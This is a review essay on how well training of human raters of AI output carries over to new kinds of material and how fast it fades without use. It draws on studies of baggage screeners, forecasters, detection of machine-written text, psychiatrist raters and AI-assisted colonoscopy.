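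Students whose threats stayed the same did better during practice. With new threats, they did worse than the other group that had practised, and no better than students who had not practised. This result is uncertain because each group had only 11 people and the reported statistics are inconsistent. Madhavan and Gonzalez report a p-value of 0.051 for the difference between groups, but the F value they give (1.92) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16. One of the two numbers must be wrong, and if it is the p-value, a difference this large could easily be due to chance. Both groups also practised on objects from the same collection, so the experiment tested the effect of keeping an object's role fixed, not the effect of showing people a wider range of threats.

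#### Learning what is safe

Muhl-Richardson and colleagues tried a different approach to unfamiliar threats, teaching people what *harmless* things look like. A screener who can recognise everything else in the bag should notice the object that doesn't belong.

In the first experiment, 60 novices each sorted X-ray images of 196 single objects into categories, with feedback. One group saw only threats, such as grenades and knives, another saw only safe items, and a third saw an equal mix of both. Everyone then had five seconds to look at each of 168 bags, half of which contained a threat that had not appeared in training.

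| Training | Threats found | Safe bags called dangerous | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats only | 74% | 38% | 1.00 |
| Safe items only | 62% | 15% | 1.46 |
| Half and half | 70% | 19% | 1.45 |

People who had studied only threats found the most threats but also raised far more false alarms, even though the researchers had told them to treat anything they didn't recognise as safe. People who had studied only safe items tended to make the opposite error and miss threats. Training on both seems the best choice for most purposes, because it halved the false alarms without a statistically significant drop in threats found.

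Some safe items in the test bags had also appeared in training, which might have given people who had studied them an unfair advantage. However, the safe-items group still did clearly better on bags with at most one such item (1.34 against 0.81).

The later experiments were less encouraging. In the second, 50 people practised grouping safe items either by meaning (wearables, multimedia, household objects) or alphabetically. Grouping by meaning should help if people learn broad concepts, but the difference in sensitivity was not significant (1.48 against 1.31). In the third, which also had 50 people, paying for accuracy made no difference. People found only about 40% of threats in bags whose contents overlapped heavily, compared with 67% in the others.

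In the fourth experiment, the hardest test of the method, 16 people had two days of enhanced training in which they sorted single items, then sets of three, and then practised on full bags. Another 16 spent the same time practising on full bags with feedback. Sensitivity was 1.62 in the trained group and 1.37 in the practice group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.072). The trained group found significantly more threats overall, though each group found fewer than half of the threats in the bags with overlapping contents. Ordinary practice with feedback compared well with a specially designed course, as it did in McCusker and Hauenstein's rater-training experiment.

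The equivalent for raters would be to study many acceptable answers as well as bad ones, which *SafeTutors* did on a small scale in its worked examples. A project that shows raters only harmful answers might train them to see harm everywhere, and their high detection rate would be misleading without their false alarm rate. Rarity has the opposite effect, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Half of the test bags contained a threat, whereas seriously harmful answers are usually rare.

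#### Professional screeners

All these people were novices with at most a few hours of training. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) summarises a study that followed 5,717 working screeners over four years. Their detection improved quickly over about the first 50 hours of computer-based training and more slowly after that. European rules require at least six hours of image training and testing every six months, so a screener who did only the minimum would need more than four years to reach 50 hours. Few AI projects that describe their training give raters close to 50 hours of practice.

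Even so, screeners' expertise seems to be narrow. Hättenschwiler and colleagues gave 112 screeners and 128 students two search tasks: finding a perfectly formed letter T among Ls and misshapen Ts, and finding guns and knives in X-ray images. The screeners did better only on the X-rays, and people's performance on one task had little to do with their performance on the other. The screeners were 18 years older on average, which may have hidden a small advantage in searching generally, but a large one should still have been visible.

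### Training in general judgement

Developers might hope to train general judgement, so that raters can handle cases very different from those they trained on. A rater who reasons better about evidence should be better at assessing answers about drugs, agent transcripts and new kinds of material.

Attempts to train general mental abilities have a poor record. *Cognitive Training*, a review covering music lessons, video games and "brain-training" exercises, finds that people get better at the exercises and at similar tasks, but finds no overall improvement on distant tasks (far transfer). An earlier analysis by the same researchers and others pooled the existing meta-analyses and found that the average effect on distant tasks was zero after adjusting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

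Teaching people specific ways of reasoning has worked better. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, entered volunteers in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The project randomly assigned some of them to a course on reasoning with probabilities, which took less than an hour and included advice to start from how often similar events have happened. The volunteers then estimated the chances of elections, conflicts and other events that the course hadn't covered. Chang and colleagues (2016) report that the course improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over the four years.

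The improvement is in the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. In its simplest form, a person who gave a 70% chance to something that then happened scores 0.3², or 0.09. Forecasting 71.5% instead would cut that score by 10%. This is a small gain on any one question, but a good result for an hour's work, and the random assignment makes it credible. The test was also closer to the training than the variety of topics suggests, because the volunteers studied forecasting and then forecast in a tournament that the course was designed for. For the medical rater, the equivalent would be rating chatbot answers on new subjects. The result is weaker evidence about moving to agent transcripts.

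Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether training would transfer to a seemingly unrelated task. They gave 290 graduate students in professional programmes a single session designed to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Depending on the timetable, students had the session before or after working on a business case. Nobody told them that the case was a test. It was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and students had to decide whether a racing team should compete despite a history of engine failures. Those who had already been trained were less likely to choose to race, the worse option, which a selective reading of the evidence supported.

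The surprise test is a strength because it comes closer than most studies to measuring what people will do without a reminder. However, the timetable decided who was trained first, and students in different time slots may have differed in other ways. Each student also made only one decision, and the right answer was the cautious one. Training that only made people more cautious (a change in threshold) would therefore have produced the same result as training that made them less biased (a change in sensitivity). The researchers also analysed the students' written reasoning and found that trained students tested the favoured hypothesis in a less one-sided way, which supports the view that training reduced bias. A second case in which the bold choice was right would have been a better check.

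Raters could fail in the same way. After a course on overlooked harms, a rater might give lower scores to every agent transcript. The rater would then catch more bad transcripts, which would look like transfer unless the developer also included transcripts in which the agent did nothing wrong.

### Which features of training help

The most consistent evidence is that skills carry over better when training resembles the task. Performance fell when the knives changed, screeners' skill did not extend to letters, and brain training did not improve performance on tasks unlike the trained ones. Grossman and Salas recommend practice in conditions that resemble the workplace. If a developer knows that raters will move to agent transcripts, the most reliable preparation is practice on such transcripts. But according to the National Academies chapter, training can't generally anticipate the full range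 of circumstances people will meet. This is particularly true when the product changes every few months.

Varied practice is the usual answer to that problem. Baldwin and colleagues describe a college baseball team in which some players practised against 15 fastballs, then 15 curveballs, then 15 change-ups, while others faced the same 45 pitches in an unpredictable order. The players who faced the unpredictable order hit worse in practice but better in games. Grossman and Salas also report that training by demonstration transfers better when trainees see both good and bad examples, which fits the advantage of mixed training in Muhl-Richardson's first experiment. One baseball team is not much evidence, and none of these findings shows how many kinds of example are enough. But varied practice can lower scores during a course while improving performance afterwards, so a developer who picks the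 course with the best scores on the final practice set may pick the wrong one. Trainees' opinions won't help with the choice either, because learners and trainers usually prefer practising one thing at a time and believe they have learned more from it.

It is harder to say how much feedback contributes. In all the baggage experiments described here in which people practised, the comparison groups got feedback too, so differences between groups can't show its effect. The best evidence is still McCusker and Hauenstein's finding that feedback improved raters' accuracy beyond what practice alone achieved, but that was on similar cases. Baldwin and colleagues add that people often transfer more if they try to produce an answer before they see the expert's. Rater training usually works this way already, unless the trainer reveals the reference rating before raters give their own.

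The evidence for stating principles comes mainly from the forecasting course, which taught several at once, so it's unclear which of them helped. Sorting examples under broader headings did not measurably help the novice screeners. A principle probably has to tell people what to do with a case they don't recognise. "Omissions can be serious" would give the medical rater little help with a 60-step transcript, but "List what the agent changed, then check that its closing message mentions each change" would lead the rater to the deleted record, even if no training example had involved one.

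## Transfer in people who judge AI output

Researchers can easily score a baggage screener because a bag either contains a knife or does not. Most judgements of AI output cannot be checked against a known answer. An exception is judging whether a person or a model wrote a text. This makes it a convenient task for testing training, but it is a different skill from judging how good or safe the text is.

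### Spotting machine-written text

Clark, August and colleagues (*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, 2021) began by testing untrained people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read five short texts and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 58% of the time when the machine-written texts came from GPT-2, and 50% of the time, no better than chance, when they came from its successor, GPT-3.

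The researchers then gave 1,170 new participants one of three short lessons on GPT-3's writing. Some read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Others judged three practice texts and saw the right answer, with an explanation, after each. The rest did the same with three pairs of texts, each pairing a text by a person with one by GPT-3. Everyone then judged five texts.

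| Training | Stories | News | Recipes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| Practice texts | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Practice pairs | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant gain overall, and it was small (d = 0.25). They seemed to help more with stories than with news, but no gain within a single genre was significant, so the differences between genres may be due to chance. The untrained scores also came from the earlier experiment, whose participants may have differed from those in this one. Agreement between raters stayed very low, with Krippendorff's alpha at most 0.11.

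The practice texts did change how people judged. Remarks about content rose from 25% to 50% of the reasons they gave. With stories, people caught 53% of the machine-written texts after practice, compared with 36% without it. A larger share of their "machine" verdicts was also right (58%, up from 47%), so the gain did not come only from saying "machine" more often. But confidence grew faster than accuracy. Untrained people chose "definitely" for about half of their answers, and people who had practiced chose it for almost two-thirds, though they were right only 55% of the time.

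The test texts were new, but each participant practised and was tested on the same genre, and GPT-3 wrote all the machine texts in both practice and test. The instructions came closest to a general principle because they were the same for all three genres, but they had no significant effect.

Three practice texts may be too few. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each with one by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked which was which. They randomly assigned people to learn the answer after each pair or to see their results only at the end.

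People who got feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Their odds of being right rose by about 5% with each pair of texts, while the group without feedback did not improve. These scores aren't comparable with those of Clark's team, because choosing between two texts is probably easier than judging one. People who often used AI did no better than those who rarely did, so exposure without feedback doesn't seem to be enough.

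Nobody told the participants what to look for, but feedback seems to have corrected some false beliefs. Most people found the AI passages easier to read, yet they tended to assume the more readable passage was the human one. Those who got feedback relied on this assumption less. People without feedback also tended to take formal or static writing as a sign of AI, while those with feedback were less influenced by these qualities.

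Confidence was about the same in both groups, at 4.2 and 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Without feedback, people were less accurate when they felt more confident, and they were right less than half the time when they chose the top of the scale. With feedback, their most confident answers were much more accurate. However, once the researchers controlled for other factors, the link between confidence and accuracy in the feedback group was not significant (p = 0.086). Feedback clearly reduced misplaced confidence, but whether it made confidence a good guide to accuracy is less certain.

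Every pair was new, and the passages came from many genres in random order, so the improvement suggests that some learning carried over between genres. But a single version of GPT-4o wrote all the AI passages from the same prompt, at a setting that makes its output as predictable as possible. In one published example, a mushroom expert in the AI passage says "I love" in sentence after sentence. Someone who learned to look for that kind of repetition might be no better at spotting another model's writing. Participants also received feedback until the last pair, so the experiment did not test how they would do without it.

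### Annotators who saw the answers

Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (*DIALFORK*, 2026) found less sign of learning in people who checked chatbots' conversations. The chatbots had steps to follow, such as asking which flat a user wanted to see before booking a viewing. In most conversations, the researchers at some point gave the chatbot a different instruction, such as to skip steps.

Thirty volunteers made 526 judgements of 428 conversations. They first rated how well the chatbot had followed its steps. Then they read an extra instruction and said whether the chatbot had acted on it and, if so, from which turn. Some of these instructions were decoys that the chatbot had never received. Afterwards, the volunteers could see the real instruction and where it entered the conversation beside their own answer, but they did not get a score.

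The researchers looked for learning because annotators who had worked out how the conversations were made would be less useful for checking them. Teaching the annotators was not a goal.

| | First third of each person's work | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the start of the new behaviour to within one turn | 77% | 84% | 76% |
| Confirmed a real instruction | 92% | 86% | 96% |
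| Confirmed a decoy | 33% | 22% | 17% |

Burdisso and colleagues reasonably conclude from the first row that annotators did not learn how the conversations were made, but annotators may still have learned something. By the end they confirmed half as many decoys and still recognised real instructions, which suggests that their sensitivity increased. This evidence is weak because the design implies only about 50 to 60 decoys in each third, so the fall could be chance. There was also no group without feedback, so any improvement could have come from practice alone.

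The *DIALFORK* annotators had little room to improve at finding the start of the new behaviour. The chatbot's steps were on the screen, and when annotators were wrong, they nearly always marked the start too late, which can happen because a new instruction sometimes takes a turn or two to show. The Czech participants began with false beliefs that feedback could correct. They also saw whether each answer was right, while the annotators had to compare their answers with the truth themselves. Either difference could explain why feedback had a clearer effect in the Czech experiment.

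Annotators saw a new conversation each time, but most worked with the same set of steps throughout. The study therefore shows little about whether they could have applied what they learned to a chatbot with different steps.

### What crowdworkers carried to the next task

Unlike the experiments above, Ho and Yin (2018), in *Working in Pairs*, deliberately varied how closely the later cases resembled the earlier ones. For each question, crowdworkers compared photographs of two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient, such as protein. Some workers discussed the first two questions with a partner, and others answered them alone. Both groups then answered two more questions alone.

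In three experiments, the researchers varied whether the later questions depended on the same fact as the first two. They also varied whether workers read an expert's explanation after each discussion.

| Later questions | Expert explanation | Workers | Did the discussion group do better alone afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact | No | 386 | No (p = 0.84) |
| Chosen at random | Yes | 432 | No (p = 0.38) |
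| Same fact | Yes | 334 | Yes (p = 0.02) |

The improvement in the last row probably came from the explanation. In a further experiment with 494 workers, both groups read explanations but only one had discussions. On later questions, the error rate was 22.7% for workers who had answered alone and 27.3% for those who had discussed, which is not a significant difference.

Judging by the workers' chats, discussion may not have been enough because it settled individual questions without producing a general rule. Two people might agree that pancakes with peanut butter have more protein than pancakes with banana, but that doesn't help much if the next question compares peanut butter with cream cheese. An expert's explanation that nuts are a good source of protein helps with both questions. Many AI projects have raters discuss their disagreements, and those discussions may also fail to improve later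 judgments unless somebody states the general point.

These results fit the idea that skills carry over to the extent that tasks share elements, but they are weaker evidence than they appear to be in the table. A significant result in one experiment and a non-significant one in another don't show that the two effects differ, and Ho and Yin did not test the difference directly. The workers also had only two training questions, and the test followed within minutes.

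In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used questions that usually took several web searches to answer. Workers trained on two questions and then tried up to five new ones. The questions shared a format but otherwise had so little in common that the researchers expected any benefit from training to depend on transfer. Between 362 and 397 workers started each version.

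| Training | Workers who answered at least one test question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 48% |
| Solving two questions | 25% | 54% |
| Solving two questions and seeing an expert's solution after each | 26% | 51% |
| Reading two expert solutions | 52% | 61% |
| Checking two other workers' solutions | 44% | 55% |

Reading expert solutions was the most effective and the cheapest training, at 20 cents per worker compared with about $2.40 for solving practice questions. Workers who read expert solutions dropped out at about the same rate as those with no training, so the comparison between them is fairly reliable. Only about a quarter of the workers who had to solve practice questions reached the test. If more motivated workers were more likely to stay, the scores for the two kinds of training that used practice questions are probably too high.

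Workers gained least from solving a question and then seeing the expert's solution, which is surprising because this is close to how most rater training works. Workers trained this way did better than any other group on one test question (84%, against 67% with no training) and worse than any other group on another (26%, against 43%). A common mistake on the first question was to answer only one part of it, and these workers were less prone to that mistake than any other group.

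Doroudi and colleagues suspect that these workers looked for their own mistakes and ignored the rest of the expert's method. They could also skip the solution without reading it, whereas workers who only read solutions had to wait 30 seconds before moving on. Ho and Yin's workers had to spend at least 15 seconds on each explanation.

The medical rater could learn from feedback in the same limited way. After missing a wrong dose in a practice answer, the rater might start checking doses but ignore how the trainer checked the other claims. Doroudi and colleagues suggest asking people how the expert's approach differed from their own. They did not test this, but the question would be easy to add to a rater's practice session.

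Checking other workers' solutions helped less, but it doesn't require an expert. Workers who checked longer solutions tended to do better on the test, and whether those solutions were correct made no clear difference. In a second experiment, workers who checked one short solution and one long one did about as well as workers who read expert solutions. Doroudi and colleagues say that checking long solutions can be even more effective than reading expert ones, but the two were about equal in the main comparison.

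### Raters who are already experts

A developer could try to avoid these problems by hiring professionals, who have years of training rather than a few minutes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first attended a 90-minute session in which they rated practice replies and discussed where their ratings differed. They then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using detailed descriptions of each score.

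The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on every quality they rated, though they should have agreed fairly well if shared professional training leads to shared ratings in a new task. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to users with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where a bad reply could do great harm.

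The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a reply was clear about the limits of what an AI can do. Psychiatrist C gave 92% of the replies a 2, because hardly any explicitly reminded the user that the reply came from an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4.

Jafari and colleagues argue that such disagreements come from different clinical philosophies and that better training or measurement would not resolve them. The interviews support the first claim, since each psychiatrist described a consistent approach. The second claim goes beyond the evidence, because the study tested only one short session. Some of the disagreement about limits could also come from the form, which had no separate items for whether the reply said it came from an AI and whether it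 *should* have.

The low agreement doesn't prove that professional training failed to transfer, because psychiatrists often disagree in their ordinary work too. In trials of the diagnostic manual DSM-5, agreement between clinicians ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. The psychiatrists may have brought existing disagreements to the new task. We also can't tell how much the 90-minute session helped, because the study had no ratings from before it and no group that went without it. The psychiatrists' average ratings were between 3.6 and 4.2, and if most replies were about equally good, even modest differences between raters would make the correlation low.

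Agreement also depended on which model wrote the reply. On the question of limits, ratings from the same psychiatrists, using the same scale, deviated from their average by 0.92 points for GPT-5's replies and 0.76 points for replies from xAI's Grok-4. A developer who has measured agreement on one model's answers can't assume it will be as high for the next model.

### The missing experiment

A brief search found no study that trained people to give feedback on one kind of AI output and then tested them on another. Some projects could have run such a test with small changes. Clark and colleagues had practice texts for each of three genres, so they could have given the practice stories to some of the people who judged recipes. The *MENLO* project could have followed its English practice tests with tests in each annotator's own language, to see whether a good score in English predicted good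 ratings in Thai or Polish.

The gap may exist partly because few projects train annotators in a way that would make such a test worthwhile. Only about 15% of the machine-learning papers reviewed in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) mentioned training with feedback or discussion.

Without such a study, it is unclear how much of a gain remains when the material changes. Feedback raised accuracy by almost ten percentage points in the Czech experiment. If the researchers had then switched to a different model's writing, most of that gain might have remained, as it did when McCarley's team gave people new knives to find, or it might have disappeared. It is also unclear whether the results apply to judgements of harm. The questions about authorship, nutrition and web searches all have right answers that a trainer can reveal, and the only study here that covered harm did not measure the effect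 of training.

There is even less evidence about what people remember later, because the training experiments tested people in the same session. Doroudi and colleagues mention one exception, a study by Moraveji and colleagues in which people given tips on web searching became more efficient and were still more efficient at similar searches a week later.

If the medical rater moves to agent transcripts, Ho and Yin's results suggest that the training will help most when scoring a transcript requires a general point that a trainer explained. But this is a guess based on results from photographs of meals, and the developer could get much better evidence by asking the rater to score a few dozen transcripts with known errors.

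## How fast a trained skill fades without use

If the medical rater does no rating for six months before starting on the agent transcripts, some of the skill will probably have faded, even for answers about common drugs. *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (Arthur, Naber and colleagues, 2024) defines skill decay as a drop in performance after a period of non-use. This definition excludes shifts in the standards of raters who work every day, which have other causes.

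*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) traces two main explanations for decay through the older literature. Memories may weaken if nothing renews them, or skills learned later may interfere with earlier ones. If interference matters most, a rater who spends six months marking essays on a different five-point scale could come back worse than one who spends them on holiday.

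### How relearning hides the loss

Some of the earliest researchers on skill decay experimented on themselves. In a 1906 study, Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Hill went back to typing after 25 years without practice, and again when over 80 years old. People in these early studies could not match their old performance at first, but they relearned the skill in less time than they had taken to learn it.

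Decay is hard to measure because people recover some of the skill during the test. Suppose a medical rater matched the reference rating on 17 of 20 answers (85%) at the end of training. Six months later, the developer gives the rater 80 answers in four sets of 20. The rater matches 13 in the first set, then 15, 16 and 17. That is 61 out of 80, or 76%, which looks like a loss of nine percentage points. But in the first set, before the rater had much chance to relearn, the loss was 20 points.

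Arthur, Naber and colleagues found that a little practice after a break can reduce the measured loss of skill. They trained 81 students for five hours on a computer simulation of an oil-rig rescue, which the students played both alone and in teams of three. After an average break of 73 days, some teams began with a team mission, while in others each member first played a mission alone, which took ten minutes at most. The teams that began together had lost more skill (d = 0.71), but the size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 27 teams.

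Estimates of skill decay also depend on how researchers analyse a test. In *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (Ackerman and Tatel, 2024), 150 people practised two air traffic control tasks and two versions of a search task, then returned after a month. Different ways of measuring and analysing the same performance led to biased conclusions about decay, especially when people were relearning.

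Raters probably relearn less during a test without feedback, but rereading the scale and seeing a range of answers may still restore some of what they learned in training.

### What two meta-analyses found

In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of skill decay, which combined 189 data points from 53 articles. According to Tatel, they found almost no loss within a day of training (d = −0.01) and a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person would then perform worse than about 92% of people did before the break.

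The results in between don't form a smooth decline. Tatel lists them for 178 of the data points, which show a slightly smaller loss after a year. Tatel also repeats the analysis using only studies published by 1998 on skills with a physical component. The table shows the change in performance (d), with the number of data points in brackets.

| Time without use | 1998 meta-analysis | Tatel's repeat, accuracy only |
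|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | −1.01 (89)* | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| Over a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

*Excludes gaps of less than a day.

In the 1998 data, longer breaks went with larger losses overall (r = −0.51). But the losses appear larger after a few days than after two months, which is unlikely to be how any one person forgets. Each row combines studies of different tasks, so the loss in a row can be large because its tasks were easy to forget. The figure for breaks of over a year is based on only three data points.

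The difference in the first row may matter for raters. Arthur's team included memory tasks, such as learning nonsense syllables, but Tatel left them out. Tatel also searched different databases, so the choice of tasks may not explain the whole difference. But that explanation fits two older reviews, which concluded that people retain practised skills better than memorised facts. A rater who has memorised the 48 sub-risks in *SafeTutors* might forget some within days. That would do less harm if the rating form listed them.

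Arthur's team also found that performance declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (−1.15 against −0.75), and that accuracy declined more than speed (−1.02 against −0.33). Rating AI output is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters most, so both comparisons suggest that the skill fades relatively fast. However, 111 of the 178 data points came from artificial laboratory tasks, which have little in common with judging a chatbot's answer.

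A much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), combined 1,344 effects from 457 reports. It estimated how much people lost per month rather than grouping breaks by length. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and speed by 0.06. People had lost half of their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13.

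This research includes few long breaks. In the dissertation, which reports an earlier version of the analysis, 44% of the 493 breaks were shorter than a week and only 29 were longer than six months. The estimates for breaks of six months or more therefore depend heavily on a straight line fitted mostly to shorter breaks.

A bigger problem for AI work is that the 2025 meta-analysis covers only skills with a motor component, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe. Tatel's criteria excluded multiple-choice tests, spoken answers and visual search. Raters click on a score, but their skill is in judging the answer, so a study of people rating chatbot answers would not have qualified. The monthly rate can illustrate how decay could affect a rater's accuracy, but it is not an estimate of the actual effect.

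### What changes the rate

Tatel and Ackerman list occasional use among the factors that may affect how fast a skill fades. In one study that Tatel cites, physicians who used a skill more often were more proficient at it (r = 0.60), though hospitals may also give more of the work to physicians who do it well. In another, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they first earned their certificates.

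Overlearning, or continuing to practise after reaching the required standard, may also help. A 1992 meta-analysis found that it improved retention (d = 0.63). Arthur's team found little evidence of a benefit in 1998, but 87% of the studies they reviewed didn't report enough detail to show how much people had overlearned. This matters for AI projects because many stop training once a rater scores 80% on a practice test.

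Instructions can change how fast a skill appears to fade, because people can trade speed for accuracy. A rater who returns after six months might match their old accuracy by taking twice as long over each answer. If the developer told raters to be careful and recorded only their accuracy, it would miss the loss of speed.

#### Do complex skills fade faster?

Researchers disagree about whether complex tasks are harder to forget. In a 1987 review, Marshall Farr argued that they are if they are well organised, because they take more thought to learn. Wang and colleagues found mixed evidence for this in a 2013 meta-analysis of training relevant to workplaces. People lost less skill on tasks with many steps than on tasks with few (−0.26 against −0.50), but more when the steps needed close coordination than when they didn't (−0.45 against −0.29). The 1998 result for cognitive tasks also counts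 against Farr's view, to the extent that complex tasks demand more thought.

Arthur, Naber and colleagues suggest that complex skills may only appear to last longer than simple ones, because complex tasks take longer to perform and so give people more time to relearn during a test. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people's performance on a complex command-and-control simulation fell by just 0.11 standard deviations after eight weeks. People may have retained the skill, or they may have relearned it during the test.

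This could mislead a developer who compares different kinds of rating. The medical rater has time to remember what to look for while reading a 60-step agent transcript, before reaching the step with the error, but not while reading a two-sentence answer about a drug. If the rater does better on the transcripts than on the short answers after six months away, the skill of judging transcripts has not necessarily lasted longer.

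### A worked example

Suppose training raises a rater's accuracy by 0.5 standard deviations, which is Roch and colleagues' estimate of the average effect of frame-of-reference training. How much is left after a break depends on whether people lose a constant amount each month or a constant share of what remains. With *t* as the number of months without rating, the figures from Tatel and Ackerman give two formulas:

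- constant loss: gain left = 0.5 − 0.08*t* (and never below zero)
- proportional loss: gain left = 0.5 × (½)^(*t*/6.5)

| Months without rating | Gain left, constant loss | Gain left, proportional loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.14 |

Just after training, the average trained rater is more accurate than 69% of untrained ones. If the loss is constant, that figure falls to 51% after six months, which makes the rater about as accurate as an untrained new hire. If the loss is proportional, it falls to 60%, which preserves about half of the gain.

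Both formulas use results from the same meta-analysis, but they give different results here because our rater gained less than the people in it. Losing 0.08 standard deviations a month for 6.5 months adds up to 0.52. If that was half of what people had gained, they gained about one standard deviation, twice as much as the rater. For a gain that large, the two formulas give the same result at 6.5 months.

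Proportional loss seems more plausible when the gain is small, since a person with less to forget should forget less. This is a guess, and nobody has established either rate for people who rate AI output.

### How long frame-of-reference training lasts

Two experiments directly tested the effects of rater training after a break. Gorman and Rentsch (2016), in *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training*, extended their 2009 experiment by testing raters immediately after training and again two weeks later. Trained raters' judgements and schemas were closer to the experts' than those of a control group, and both benefits remained after two weeks. Roch and O'Sullivan (2003), in *Frame of reference rater training issues*, also found that the training could improve accuracy when raters waited two weeks before rating anything.

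These results show that the training doesn't wear off completely within days, but they give a developer little evidence about a break of several months. In the worked example, two weeks would remove only 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations from a gain of 0.5, far too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. Raters who were going to lose the whole gain in six months could therefore seem to have kept almost all of it after two weeks.

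Gorman and Rentsch also found that raters retained some of the experts' schema, or way of organising behaviour. This is more encouraging than the accuracy result alone. Raters who remembered only a few practice cases might stay accurate for a while on similar cases, but a retained schema should also help with cases they hadn't practised. However, both results were measured after only two weeks, and the raters were judging people's performance, not a chatbot's.

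### AI assistance as a form of disuse

People can stop using a skill while still doing the job. Suppose a second model reads each agent transcript first and flags the steps that look wrong. The medical rater checks those steps and skims the rest. After a few months, the rater has had plenty of practice at judging flagged steps but very little at finding errors without help, which the developer needs whenever the model misses one.

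#### The Polish study

The most prominent evidence that a trained skill can fade without use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland began using an AI system that detects possible growths during the examination, but doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after.

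*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study of 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI assistance was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but that difference was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

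The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. That should have raised detection slightly, which makes the drop more convincing. Zhou points out that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect how much they find.

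Workload is another possible cause. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that people with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

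Examinations with AI also found fewer adenomas than unaided ones had before. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* gives the rate as 25.3% (186 of 734). If AI normally helps doctors find more, the figures fit two explanations. A heavier workload or a change in patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI, or the doctors may have become less attentive and the AI made up only part of the loss.

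There is some evidence that doctors change their habits when they use AI. An earlier study by Troya and colleagues found that their eyes travelled less across the screen. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two critics of the study by Budzyń and colleagues, infer that doctors wait for the system's markings instead of searching for themselves. But in a letter published with theirs, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

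#### Later evidence

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

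| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

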